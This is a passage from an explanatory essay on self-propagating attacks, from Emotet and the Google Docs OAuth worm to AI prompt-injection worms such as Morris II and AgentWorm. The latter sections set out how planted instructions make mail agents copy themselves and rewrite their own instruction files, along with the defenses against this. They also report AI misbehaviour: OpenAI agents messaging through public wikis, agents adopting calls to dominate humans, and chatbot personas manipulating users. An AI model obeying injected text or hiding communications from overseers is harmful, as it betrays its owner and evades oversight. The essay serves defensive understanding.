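An infected machine elsewhere, not Lisa's computer, sent the reply through a mail account that the operators had stolen from another victim. Kryptos Logic found that Emotet forged the sender's address and therefore recommended SPF and DKIM, which would have been useless against ILOVEYOU. But these checks could not catch a message that showed Lisa's name next to the stolen account's real address, so Talos advised readers to watch for familiar names with unfamiliar addresses. The operators needed a constant supply of accounts because three-quarters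 of the stolen logins lasted less than a day. Talos collected 202,675 stolen logins in ten months.

Talos also ran copies of Emotet in an isolated test system and examined the mail they tried to send. In April 2019, about 8.5 percent of it included a stolen conversation. The share rose to almost a quarter after the botnet resumed activity that September, following a summer pause. Unit 42's *Case Study* calls such replies much more effective than cruder lures. The growing share suggests that Emotet's operators agreed, but Talos counted messages sent, not messages opened, so its figures don't measure how much more effective the replies were.

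Emotet replied to real correspondence, so it spread between organizations whose staff emailed each other. Jaeson Schultz of Cisco Talos said in early 2020 that the more someone had written to a victim, the more likely they were to receive Emotet's mail. In December 2019 Talos saw a rapid rise in messages to US military and government addresses, which Schultz attributed to the infection of one or more people who worked for or with the government. One message went to an employee of Senator Cory Booker and appeared to come from a colleague in the same office. Administrators had been able to block Melissa with one simple rule, but this didn't work against Emotet because each reply had its own subject and quoted text.

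After law enforcement disrupted Emotet's first botnet, Talos saw similar replies delivering another malicious program, SquirrelWaffle, from mid-September 2021. The replies usually matched the language of the stolen conversation, according to Talos' text as republished by Cymulate.

### How often one hijacked account leads to another

The best measurements of how well real accounts work for attackers come from *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019). In lateral phishing, an attacker sends phishing emails from a hijacked work account. The researchers examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organizations sent between April and October 2018, and found 154 hijacked accounts that had sent phishing emails to 101,276 people. People ran these attacks, so this was not a worm, but like a worm, a chain of hijacked accounts needs a reproduction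 number above 1 to grow.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if a recipient's account soon sent closely related phishing emails of its own. By that test, 17 of the 154 accounts, or 11 percent, led to at least 23 more. That gives

R = 23 / 154 ≈ 0.15,

which is far too low for a chain to sustain itself.

This is an underestimate because it leaves out victims at other organizations, accounts the attacker took over but did not use for phishing, and attacks nobody detected. About 59,500 of the recipients were outside the sender's organization. If they fell for the emails at the same rate as colleagues, R would rise to about 0.36. For R to reach 1, the true number of newly hijacked accounts would have to be nearly seven times the number the researchers found. Attackers had therefore probably hijacked most of the 154 accounts in some other way.

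The success rate per recipient was also low. The median successful attacker took over one new account for every 542 colleagues they wrote to, and the best took over one for every 26. In the Indiana experiment, 72 percent of students gave their password to an apparent friend. Part of the gap exists because the studies counted successes differently. The Indiana researchers recorded every valid password, while Ho and colleagues recorded only accounts that then sent phishing emails.

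The attackers also made little use of personal relationships. Only 44 of the 154 wrote to a large share of the account owner's recent contacts. Another 63 wrote mostly to people with no close connection to the owner, and 39 wrote to colleagues throughout the organization. In 7 percent of incidents, the emails used content specific to the recipient or organization, and just 3 of 180 addressed recipients by name. Most of the emails announced a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. Ho and colleagues suggest that generic emails may have worked well enough that tailoring them was not worth the effort, but they could not confirm this with their data.

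Of the 107 attackers who received at least one reply, 27 wrote back to reassure a suspicious recipient, with answers such as "Yes I sent it to you". Asking the sender whether a message is real is sensible only by phone or another route that the attacker does not control.

### The Google Docs worm

Trojans had been spreading through social networks for years before 2017, but they still had to infect each victim's computer. *Modeling the Propagation of Trojan Malware in Online Social Networks* (Faghani and Nguyen, 2017) describes how the trojans posted a link to a supposed video under the victim's name and told friends who clicked it to install a plug-in before watching. Between November 2014 and November 2016, researchers found almost 600 variants of one such trojan, Kilim, on Facebook.

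On May 3, 2017, a worm spread through Gmail without installing a program on the victim's computer. It relied on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an outside app access to their account without revealing their password. A permission screen shows the app's name and what it would be able to do, and the user clicks a button to allow it. People routinely grant this access to apps such as calendars and, more recently, AI assistants that handle their mail.

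The victim received what looked like an invitation from a contact to view a file in Google Docs. The link led to real Google sign-in pages, Gizmodo reported, because the attacker had registered an app with Google under the name "Google Docs". The app asked for access to the victim's mail and contacts. If the victim agreed, it sent the same invitation to people on the victim's contact list, according to Google's *Protecting you against phishing* (2017).

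The web address was genuine, so checking it, as phishing advice usually recommends, would have reassured a careful user. The deception was in the app's name, which made a stranger's app look like one of Google's own products, much as the hidden file extension had disguised ILOVEYOU.

Google ended the campaign within about an hour. Members of its security team said they removed the app 30 minutes after the first report, according to Gizmodo. Google said the worm had affected fewer than 0.1 percent of users. Because Gmail had about a billion users, Threatpost and others reported up to a million victims, but that figure is only an upper limit. Google did not define "affected", but it wrote of re-securing the affected accounts, which suggests that it meant people who had granted access and not everyone who received an invitation.

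Google could act this quickly because it had registered the app, controlled the app's access to people's accounts and ran the mail service the worm spread through. By revoking that access, Google stopped the worm in every account at once, even if the owner hadn't noticed it. In the formula for R, this reduces *k* to zero for all existing infections. Nobody could recall ILOVEYOU's script once people had received it, but recipients of the Google Docs invitation had only a link, which stopped working when Google removed the app.

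In a statement reprinted by Fordham University (2017), Google said the campaign had accessed and used contact information, but that its investigations had found no other exposed data.

The worm's speed also made it easier to detect. Cloudmark (2017), an email security company, began flagging the messages as spam within a minute of the first ones. It thought the same false app might have lasted much longer if the attacker had sent it only to a few chosen targets. Google's quick response is therefore good evidence about conspicuous worms, but not about quiet attacks that use the same permission screen.

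### WhatsApp worms in Brazil and beyond

In a campaign that began on September 29, 2025, a worm called SORVEPOTEL spread through Brazil on WhatsApp, according to Sophos' *WhatsApp Worm Targets Brazilian Banking Customers* (2025). Each victim received a message in Portuguese from a friend or colleague, with a zip archive disguised as a document such as a receipt or a budget.

Trend Micro's *Self-Propagating Malware Spreading Via WhatsApp, Targets Brazilian Users* (2025) explains that the message told recipients to open the archive on a computer. The file worked only on Windows, which explains this instruction more simply than the security company's suggestion that the attackers might be after businesses. Once opened, the file installed malware that checked whether the victim was logged in to WhatsApp Web, the version that runs in a browser. If so, the malware used that session to send the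 same archive to all the victim's contacts and groups.

The campaign also delivered a trojan, Maverick, that watched for visits to 26 Brazilian bank websites and several cryptocurrency and payment sites, and could cover the page with a fake one to collect passwords. Kaspersky's *Maverick* reports that the trojan installed itself only on computers whose settings indicated they were in Brazil.

Published figures for the worm's reach count different things:

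- Trend Micro had detected 477 cases by early October, 457 of them in Brazil.
- Sophos saw the first stage of the attack on more than 1,000 computers belonging to over 400 customers.
- Kaspersky blocked 62,000 infection attempts in Brazil in the first ten days of October.

None of these figures is an estimate of how many computers the worm infected. Sophos found the tool that took control of the browser in only five infections, so few of the computers it saw probably passed the worm on. Sophos's own software may have stopped many of the other infections, so this count is weak evidence about unprotected computers.

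WhatsApp banned many infected accounts for sending spam. A ban stops the messages, but the victim loses the account and the malware stays on the computer. Kaspersky noted that WhatsApp did not block the type of file the worm used. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its servers can't inspect attachments as a mail filter does. The app on the recipient's device could refuse certain file types, however.

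The attackers quickly changed their methods. Trend Micro's *Active Water Saci Campaign Spreading Via WhatsApp Features Multi-Vector Persistence* describes a version from October 8. That version greeted each contact by name, with wording that depended on the time of day, and then sent the file and a closing message. The operators could pause and resume the spread on all infected computers from their own server. A computer that could not reach the server kept sending, so shutting down the server would not have stopped copies already running.

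A later version shows signs that AI helped to write it. According to Trend Micro's *Unraveling Water Saci's New Multi-Format, AI-Enhanced Attacks Propagated via WhatsApp*, the attackers rewrote the spreading program in Python so that it worked with three browsers instead of one and could send messages in batches. A description in the code called it a conversion from the older version, and its status messages contained emojis, which programmers rarely put in scripts that run in the background. Trend Micro considered this compelling circumstantial evidence, but not proof, that the attackers had used a language model or another code translation tool. Kaspersky said the trojan's developers had used AI to write code, though it gave little evidence. Neither company reported that AI had written the messages to victims, and the messages they describe were short templates.

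A related campaign delivered an older Brazilian banking trojan, Astaroth. Cowie, in *WhatsApp compromise leads to Astaroth deployment*, reports that the campaign was first observed on September 24, 2025, and affected more than 250 Sophos customers, with about 95 percent of the affected devices in Brazil. Cowie treats it as separate from the campaign that delivered the Maverick trojan. But Cowie's list of control servers includes one that Trend Micro links to SORVEPOTEL's October version, so Sophos and Trend Micro may be describing some of the same attacks under different names.

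In January 2026 the security company Acronis described a worm component that let the Astaroth banking trojan spread through victims' WhatsApp contacts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Astaroth banking malware returns with WhatsApp-based worm targeting Brazil* (2026). Paganini's *Astaroth banking Trojan spreads in Brazil via WhatsApp worm* (2026) adds that the component was written in Python, while the trojan itself was still written in Delphi.

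Similar attacks then appeared in Asia. Kaspersky (2026) reported in June that attackers were using hijacked WhatsApp accounts to send malicious files to the owners' contacts. Malaysia had the most victims, with others in Brazil, Singapore, Taiwan and Vietnam. The files were written in VBScript, as ILOVEYOU was, and had names that suggested invoices or bank statements. They installed legitimate remote-support software that gave the attackers access to the computer. Kaspersky did not say in its announcement whether infected computers sent the files on automatically, so this may not have been a worm. By November, agencies in Singapore, Malaysia and India had warned about malicious files on WhatsApp, according to Free Press Journal's *Don't Trust A File Just Because A Friend Sent It* (2026).

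Chat apps can also have flaws that let a worm spread without deceiving anyone. *"Zero-click" WeChat worm could hijack accounts and spread via a single call* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers built such a worm for the Chinese app WeChat. Fixing the flaw would stop that worm, but SORVEPOTEL did not rely on a comparable flaw in WhatsApp.

### Who could stop the spread

| | Emotet's replies | Google Docs worm | SORVEPOTEL |
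|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim trusted | A conversation they were already having | A contact's invitation and Google's permission screen | A file from a WhatsApp contact |
| What the victim handed over | Control of the computer and the email on it | Access to mail and contacts | Control of the computer and of a logged-in WhatsApp account |
| Who could stop the spread | Mail administrators, one organization at a time, and law enforcement | Google | WhatsApp, one account at a time, and security software on each computer |

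A worm that runs entirely inside one company's service can spread very quickly, but the company can also remove it quickly. Google needed about an hour to do so. With Emotet and SORVEPOTEL, no single organization controlled both the infected computers and the accounts that sent the messages. Emotet was still spreading more than a year after it began stealing whole emails.

The operators' persistence explains some of this difference. Emotet and SORVEPOTEL were criminal businesses that kept changing their methods, while Cloudmark suspected that the Google Docs worm's success had surprised whoever released it. A more determined attacker could have registered another app under a different name. Google would have had to find that app too, but could then have revoked its access to every account at once.

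## AI assistants that obey incoming messages

Melissa, ILOVEYOU and SORVEPOTEL spread only when a person opened a file. An AI assistant that handles someone's mail can take that person's place, because it reads each message first and may carry out any instructions in it before its owner has seen the message.

These assistants are AI agents, language models connected to tools that let them read and send messages, run programs or use accounts by themselves. They are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. CyberScoop describes an OpenAI demonstration in which an email planted in a user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's boss.

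A language model receives its owner's request, its standing rules and the text of an incoming email as one stream of words, and it has no reliable way to tell which words are instructions from its owner. In 2000, Windows treated scripts and text files as different file types, even though it hid the difference from users, but a language model can treat any sentence in an email as a command.

A mail-reading agent also gives a worm the means to spread. ILOVEYOU had to take addresses from Outlook, but an assistant already has access to its owner's contacts and writes to them every day. Many assistants also store old messages and consult them later, so an injected instruction can take effect long after it arrives.

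### Morris II

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) were the first to demonstrate that a prompt injection could spread this way. They named their worm Morris II, after the 1988 worm, and released it only among assistants they had built themselves.

Before writing a message, these assistants searched the owner's stored mail for the emails most similar to the task and gave them to the language model as background, a common technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The worm was an email containing instructions for the model to copy the email's full text into whatever it wrote and to add private information from the owner's other mail. Whenever the assistant retrieved that email, the new message could include a copy, which the recipient's assistant then stored automatically.

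The researchers used the mail of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal email became public after its collapse. Each mailbox held 100 real messages and the worm. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 3,000 messages: 1,000 each of replies, expanded drafts and new emails based on a subject line. When the assistant consulted 20 stored emails at a time, about one in five of the replies and expanded drafts carried both the worm and some private data, while the rate for new emails was lower.

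The small mailboxes probably inflated that rate. Twenty emails were a fifth of the assistant's stored emails, so even a random selection of 20 would have included the worm about 20 percent of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, it would include the worm 0.2 percent of the time. An attacker can improve those odds by writing about a subject that the victims often discuss. In one test, where the assistant retrieved 70 percent of the mailbox, it retrieved a worm that began with a paragraph about Enron 77 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for one that began with a generic greeting.

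Once retrieved, the worm survived repeated copying well. Cohen and colleagues passed it along chains of 20 mailboxes, with the model rewriting it at every step. For the first 11 steps, more than 90 percent of the messages still contained stolen data and an exact copy of the worm. By step 20, the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80 percent, depending on how many emails the assistant consulted. The rate also varied by model, staying at about 100 percent throughout for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but falling to 64 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All these models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current ones would behave.

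Cohen and colleagues call Morris II a "zero-click" worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this means only that the recipient does not have to open an attachment or follow a link. The assistant still has to store the message, retrieve it and act on it. Morris II also could not choose its recipients, because it traveled in mail that people were sending anyway. Anyone who read the draft before sending it could see the stolen data.

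### AgentWorm

By 2026 many people were running agents that could do much more than draft replies. OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers, connects a language model to more than 50 messaging services and lets it run commands and edit files. It had over 40,000 active installations in April 2026. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm for OpenClaw and tested it on an isolated network running the unmodified software.

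OpenClaw keeps an agent's standing instructions in text files, which it loads each time the agent starts. The agent followed the worm's instructions to copy them into one of these files, where they had the same authority as the owner's. Some of the instructions made the agent run the payload at each start, much as ILOVEYOU had used the Windows registry to run at startup. Others made it pass the worm on in its conversations. The researchers restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and no agent removed the worm.

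The main experiment had 2,250 trials with five language models. An attack counted as successful if the worm stayed in the file, its payload ran after a restart, and the agent then included the worm in a reply to a routine message. This happened in 63 percent of trials. The success rate was 82 percent when the worm arrived as an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, 55 percent when it arrived as a direct message, and 51 percent when it arrived through a web page. The rate was highest for add-ons perhaps because agents treat configuration changes as a normal part of setting up an add-on.

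If the target language model did not comply right away or replied with a question, the infected agent used social engineering, sending more justification or a stronger claim to authority. A conversation could last up to eight turns, and the infected agent could start over twice with a different approach.

| Model of the target agent | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | Expected from three independent attempts |
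|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% |

The last column shows what repetition alone would achieve if every attempt had the same chance as the first. All the real results are lower, so there is no sign that the new arguments worked better than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues say that repetition alone raises the chance of success, but they did not test how much the persuasion within each conversation contributed.

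The worm also spread along chains of agents, which the researchers stopped after five steps. Chains averaged 4.8 steps through add-ons and 4.1 through web pages, because each new victim fetched the same file. They averaged only 3.0 through direct messages, because each agent reworded the text and weakened its claim to authority, so that an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague.

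Zhang and colleagues estimated R by assuming that each infected agent meets five others. This gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for the most compliant model and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for the most resistant. Both are well above 1, but the researchers expect slower spread in real channels, where agents have other messages to attend to and people may notice a strange request. They also tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

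### What stopped it

Zhang and colleagues first tried adding warnings to the agent's own instructions, using wording that OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful lowered the success rate from 65 to 55 percent in the four models tested. Telling the agent to treat outside messages as data lowered it to 53 percent, and explicitly forbidding changes to its own files lowered it to 37 percent. Once the worm was in the same file as the warning, agents often gave both equal authority and followed whichever was more specific.

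The controls built into OpenClaw did better because they do not depend on the model's judgment:

| Control | Worm stays in the file | Payload runs | Agent passes the worm on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the payload, but agents still spread the worm without showing symptoms. The sandbox stopped both, because the agent could change only temporary copies of its files. Bishop had proposed much the same defense against ILOVEYOU 26 years earlier. But the sandbox is optional, and none of the 82 readable OpenClaw configurations the researchers found on GitHub had it switched on. Only 14 of those files came from active installations, and people who publish their settings may not be typical.

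In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) found that such worms do not depend on one program. They tested three agent frameworks, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes. In each framework, one message started a chain of three infections without human action. Another chain crossed from one framework to another through a shared chat channel. The worm exploited a scheduled check-in, when the program wakes an agent to read its list of tasks. Once the worm was on the list, the agent sent it out again at the next check-in. Both language models in the comparison, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but neither was among the strongest models of May 2026.

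In one framework, Zha and Wang also switched off permissions. An infected agent that was not allowed to send messages stayed infected but could not spread the worm, while one that was not allowed to write files could spread it but did not stay infected. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also kept agents from doing most useful work.

Their own defense tracks the order of events. A worm of this kind needs

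outside text written to a file → the agent reads that file → the agent takes a risky action,

where risky actions include sending messages, running commands and changing stored instructions. The defense labels text from outside and everything the agent writes after reading it. It then stops the agent from rereading labeled files while risky actions are available. If the agent has to read something from outside, such as a new message, the defense blocks risky actions afterwards. It stopped every chain the researchers had demonstrated in the one framework where they tried it. They also proved that no worm can complete the sequence, provided that the software checks every read and never loses a label.

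Strictly applied, the rule behind that guarantee would prevent a mail assistant from answering email until a person or some other trusted check had cleared the reply. A stranger's email is the kind of outside input that triggers the block, and replying is a risky action.

### Newer models

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its own models were vulnerable to self-replicating prompt injections. According to the Chinese trade report *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), the company had found them in June while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, an AI system that searches for such attacks. In the simplest case, a user asked the assistant to answer an email about a gym session. The email contained a hidden request to quote the full message in the reply, supposedly to help a scheduling system. This was an ordinary office reason, like Melissa's "document you asked for". The assistant complied,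 and its reply carried the same request to the next reader.

The vulnerable model in that case was the small GPT-5.4-mini. But a more elaborate attack through the workplace chat service Slack worked on the larger GPT-5.5, so the weakness was not limited to small or old models.

Agents can also pass on ideas without any hidden text. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put one agent with a cause to promote among five others working on a software project. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted even a call for AI to dominate humans, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread more easily. Over longer chains, many messages kept spreading after losing their original point. One that began by celebrating American technology ended as a note about the agents' dependence on Linux computers.

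A short warning about self-spreading ideas made these agents almost immune, whereas warnings only weakened AgentWorm. The experiments used different models, and AgentWorm could also arrive through add-ons, which agents have more reason to trust than a colleague's enthusiasm for a topic. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

### Events outside the laboratory

There is no well-documented case of a prompt injection worm spreading among real users' agents. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had seen no sign of self-replicating injections outside its training environments. Several real events came close in some respects.

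The security company Radware demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT rather than on an assistant built for research. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a malicious email that made ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same email to those addresses. Shutting down that server would have stopped the spread. OpenAI fixed the problem on December 16, 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

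Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had the conditions for a much larger outbreak. In January 2026 a researcher at the security company Wiz found that anyone could access its database and change any post. *Prompt Worms*, a post on a site for programmers, says hundreds of thousands of agents read those posts every four hours, although Papadopoulos and colleagues report tens of thousands of agents interacting there at its peak. An attacker could have exposed all of them to an injection at once, but neither account describes a worm that used this opportunity.

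Agents can also find ways to communicate that nobody planned. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how researchers discovered in September 2026 that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging messages through public wikis while training on a web research task. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts on one German wiki alone. The agents were cooperating on their task, not infecting one another, but a defense that monitors only email and chat would have missed this channel.

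One explanation for the lack of outbreaks is that too few people have connected agents to their mail. Miessler, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, suspects that attackers are waiting for this to change, and thinks it very likely that by late 2026 or early 2027 people will have AI reading their email and texts. He cannot know what attackers are waiting for, but the formula for R supports the rest of his reasoning. Suppose an infected assistant helps its owner write to 50 people, no filter intervenes, and one message in five carries the worm, as with Morris II. If *s* is the share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant, then

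R = 50 × *s* × 1 × 0.2 = 10*s*.

The worm would grow once more than a tenth of recipients had such an assistant. In a large mailbox, Morris II's rate would probably be much lower and the threshold higher. An agent that acts on each message as it arrives skips the retrieval step, so it would lack that protection.

An outbreak needs fewer contacts when agents share a channel. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) calculated from published injection rates that one compromised agent could start an outbreak in a channel read by ten agents, even if every agent used the most resistant model in a recent benchmark. This is a projection, and an agent that obeys an injected instruction may still fail to pass it on.

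### Whether a patch can remove the weakness

Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved, and that experts call the risk "a feature not a bug". A patch for an ordinary software flaw removes behavior that nobody wanted, but people want an assistant to act on requests in their mail. If a colleague emails to ask for the sales figures, a useful assistant finds them and drafts a reply. Whether it should send them depends on who is asking and what the owner would want, which the assistant cannot determine from the email's wording. The model has to judge, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that misleads it.

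This is a good argument against expecting a perfect fix, but it does not show that the failure rate must stay high. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 percent of test scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against those attacks and reports six times fewer failures on its hardest benchmark for direct injections. If the same sixfold reduction applied to AgentWorm's most compliant model, R would fall from 4.2 to 0.7, below the threshold of 1. Nobody has shown that it would apply there, and attackers can also use AI to search for new wording.

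OpenAI has compared prompt injection to social engineering. The Decoder objects that users can learn to recognize scams, while only the company can repair its models. The company does have to make the repairs, but the trials of phishing training suggest that people are harder to improve than models. A company can also update a model for all its users at once. Until it does, a message that fools one copy of the model will probably fool many others. Nachenberg saw this danger in everyone running the same software.

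### Permissions and confirmation

Since the model's judgment will sometimes fail, an agent also needs limits that don't depend on that judgment. The simplest is to give the agent fewer permissions. An assistant that summarizes mail doesn't need permission to send it, and one that sends mail seldom needs permission to change its own standing instructions. Removing either permission breaks part of the cycle that Zha and Wang describe.

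Getting an assistant to treat messages as data is harder. Writing this into its instructions barely slowed AgentWorm. Training works better in principle. OpenAI trains its models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions, but still calls robustness a "hard, open problem". Zha and Wang's labels enforce the distinction outside the model, but they also block many ordinary replies.

Requiring the owner to approve each message before the assistant sends it could restore those replies. Outlook introduced a similar requirement after ILOVEYOU for other programs that tried to send mail. The owner would notice a reply full of private data, but would be less likely to notice an injection that adds only a quoted email, because people expect to see quoted emails in replies. Frequent requests for approval also tire people. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenClaw user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a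 day on approvals and then relaxed the controls.

A check that flags only suspicious messages would interrupt the owner less. Cohen and colleagues built one that compares each outgoing draft with the emails the model has just read and warns the owner if too much of the text is the same. In their main test, it caught every copy of Morris II and raised a false alarm on about one harmless message in 66, or one every day or two for someone who sends 40 emails a day. It was less accurate on a different collection of mail, and they did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

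Such an attacker would have the worm reword itself. In AgentWorm, rewording made the worm harder to recognize but also weakened it, so chains of direct messages ended sooner. Zha and Wang then used language models to search for worms whose instructions survive summarizing and paraphrasing. These worms kept more of their effect than ordinary ones.

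## Chatbot personas that users passed on in 2025

In spring 2025, people began to spread a chatbot's text on purpose, whereas the AI worms built in laboratories had passed from agent to agent without anyone deciding to send them. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT posted long messages on Reddit that the chatbot had written as a persona that claimed to have become self-aware. Some added prompts that other people could paste into their own chatbots to call up a similar persona. This is the closest real case so far of an AI system's text spreading because people came to believe they should spread it.

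The fullest account is *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), an essay widely discussed among AI safety researchers. Lopez called the characters "spiral personas" because their messages kept returning to spirals, along with recursion, mirrors and awakening. She traced nearly all of them to ChatGPT, and most of those to its GPT-4o model. She found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next three months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. She suspected that a March 27 update caused the rise. Many people blamed a late-April update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, but she pointed out that it came too late.

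### From one user to the next

The cycle that Lopez describes has four steps, though not every case went through all of them:

1. During long conversations, ChatGPT begins to write as a named character that says it has "awakened". Some users started by pasting in a prompt they had found online, which Lopez calls a seed. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, an update that Lopez wrote in March 2026, adds that the character usually appeared without one.
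2. The user introduces the persona on Reddit, with a short preamble and a long manifesto by the chatbot. From then on the chatbot writes most of the user's posts, which the two sign jointly as a "dyad".
3. In about 30 percent of cases, a project follows, often at the chatbot's suggestion. The user may post seeds, found a forum or campaign for AI rights. Many also save a "spore", a longer description of their own persona that lets it continue in a new chat or on another company's model.
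4. Someone else finds a seed and pastes it into a chatbot. If it works, that person meets a similar character, and the cycle can start again.

*How AI Manipulates* (2025), a case study that Lopez published a month after her first essay, follows one user through these steps. On July 1, 2025, he pasted a 24-word seed into ChatGPT, which began to answer "from a deeper layer". When he asked what it knew about him, it made general remarks that would fit many people, then turned one of his childhood memories into a myth. Eventually it wrote new seeds for him. He put the project on GitHub, made a video in which a seed "activated" Microsoft's Copilot, and asked for donations but received none.

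Users also copied replies back and forth so that two chatbots could talk to each other. In one exchange the chatbots switched to base64, a standard encoding that looks like gibberish to people, and Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were posting. She decoded a plan with daily quotas of three short posts on X and one comment on Reddit. New recruits were to paste a seed into several AI systems and report the results. Lopez does not say that anyone carried out the plan.

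### What is copied

Users pass only text to one another. The model, the very large set of numbers that produces the chatbot's replies, stays on the company's computers, and a seed does not change it. A seed is more like a chain letter than a worm, because a person has to copy it at every step. That person also knows they are passing it on, whereas ILOVEYOU's victims thought they were only reading a letter.

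A 24-word prompt is too short to describe a character with a cosmology and a political program, so most of the character must come from the model and some from the user. A comment under Lopez's first essay compares seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. A prion transmits very little information because the other protein could already take that shape, and a seed may likewise only trigger something the model was already prone to do. Spores contain more information, such as a persona's name, history and style, but most people who made them did so for their own use.

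Lopez informally tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, which users of these forums considered less responsive than GPT-4o, and about half produced the expected kind of persona. She did not say how many trials she ran, judged the results by their general feel, and did not compare the seeds with ordinary mystical prompts, which might have worked as well. A reader who tried the 24-word seed on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API reported that the model basically ignored it, but that the version meant to match ChatGPT gave stranger answers.

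These figures allow a rough estimate of what seeds would need in order to spread by themselves. If *n* people try the seeds that one user posts, half of them get a persona, and 30 percent of those go on to a project that spreads seeds, then

R = *n* × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15*n*.

Each user who posts seeds would have to get at least seven people to try one. The threshold is probably higher, because many projects did not involve seeds and the 30 percent comes from people who were already posting in public. There is no estimate of *n*.

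However, the wave of April 2025 did not depend on R being above 1. If most personas appeared without a seed, most users did not get them from one another. The pattern resembles an outbreak of food poisoning, in which many people fall ill at once because they ate the same thing. Here the common source was GPT-4o, and copying between users added more cases.

### How far the evidence goes

Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and some on other sites. She did this without AI help, in case a model distorted the results. Her reading shows convincingly that many users followed the pattern. It cannot show how common the pattern was, because she had no defined population to sample from and could see only people who posted in public. She named heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but these are impressions because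 she had no comparison group. People who post at length about such subjects may also be more open about their drug use and health.

Nobody has counted all the cases. Lopez had recorded 115 on Reddit when she was first asked, and in October 2025 she roughly estimated the total at 2,000 to 10,000. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*), so even her upper estimate is only one in 80,000 users. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, report that many people in these communities date their change of outlook to the same spring, but that no attempt to measure the rise is available yet.

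Transcripts of conversations are even scarcer than counts. The case study is based on the only transcript Lopez had found that starts at the beginning and shows manipulation beyond flattery. There also seems to be no controlled study of how many people who see a seed use it or pass it on.

### Why people spread the text

Lopez leaned toward treating the persona as something with goals, because users with very different interests ended up posting about the same few themes, and most had not seemed like people who would start such a project. Many personas also used the word "ache" for their lack of memory between chats, and she thought this described something humans don't experience and had not written about. She considered whether the personas were friends with reasonable wishes, parasites or deliberate enemies. She thought they were most likely the means of a parasitism that nobody had planned,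 and were not themselves malicious.

*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a pseudonymous essay, disputes the argument from chatbots' shared vocabulary. Witnesses who agree on an odd detail are convincing only if they haven't copied each other. Chatbots learn from largely the same text, and by summer 2025 they were also receiving seeds and posts full of one another's phrases. The essay proposes asking models from before the boom neutral questions about the gap between chats, to see whether they still use the word "ache".

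A related experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who studied how ideas spread among AI agents, supports the critic. They noticed much the same imagery in their self-spreading prompts. They compared prompts a language model had just written with prompts that had survived several rounds of selection for how well they spread.

| Theme | Newly written prompts | Prompts selected for spread |
|---|---|---|
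| Resonance, echoes, mirrors | 29% | 22% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 96% | 99% |
| Agents as "nodes" to be aligned | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence or unity | 50% | 14% |

The imagery mostly did not become more frequent after selection, as it should have if it had become common because it helped prompts spread. The model associated these themes with self-spreading ideas from the start, as did nearly all the other models the researchers tried. Removing the themes made prompts somewhat less successful on average, especially harmful ones, but some prompts spread well without them. The experiment shows that similar imagery can appear in many places without a common plan, but it does not show what appeals to people, because the recipients were AI agents.

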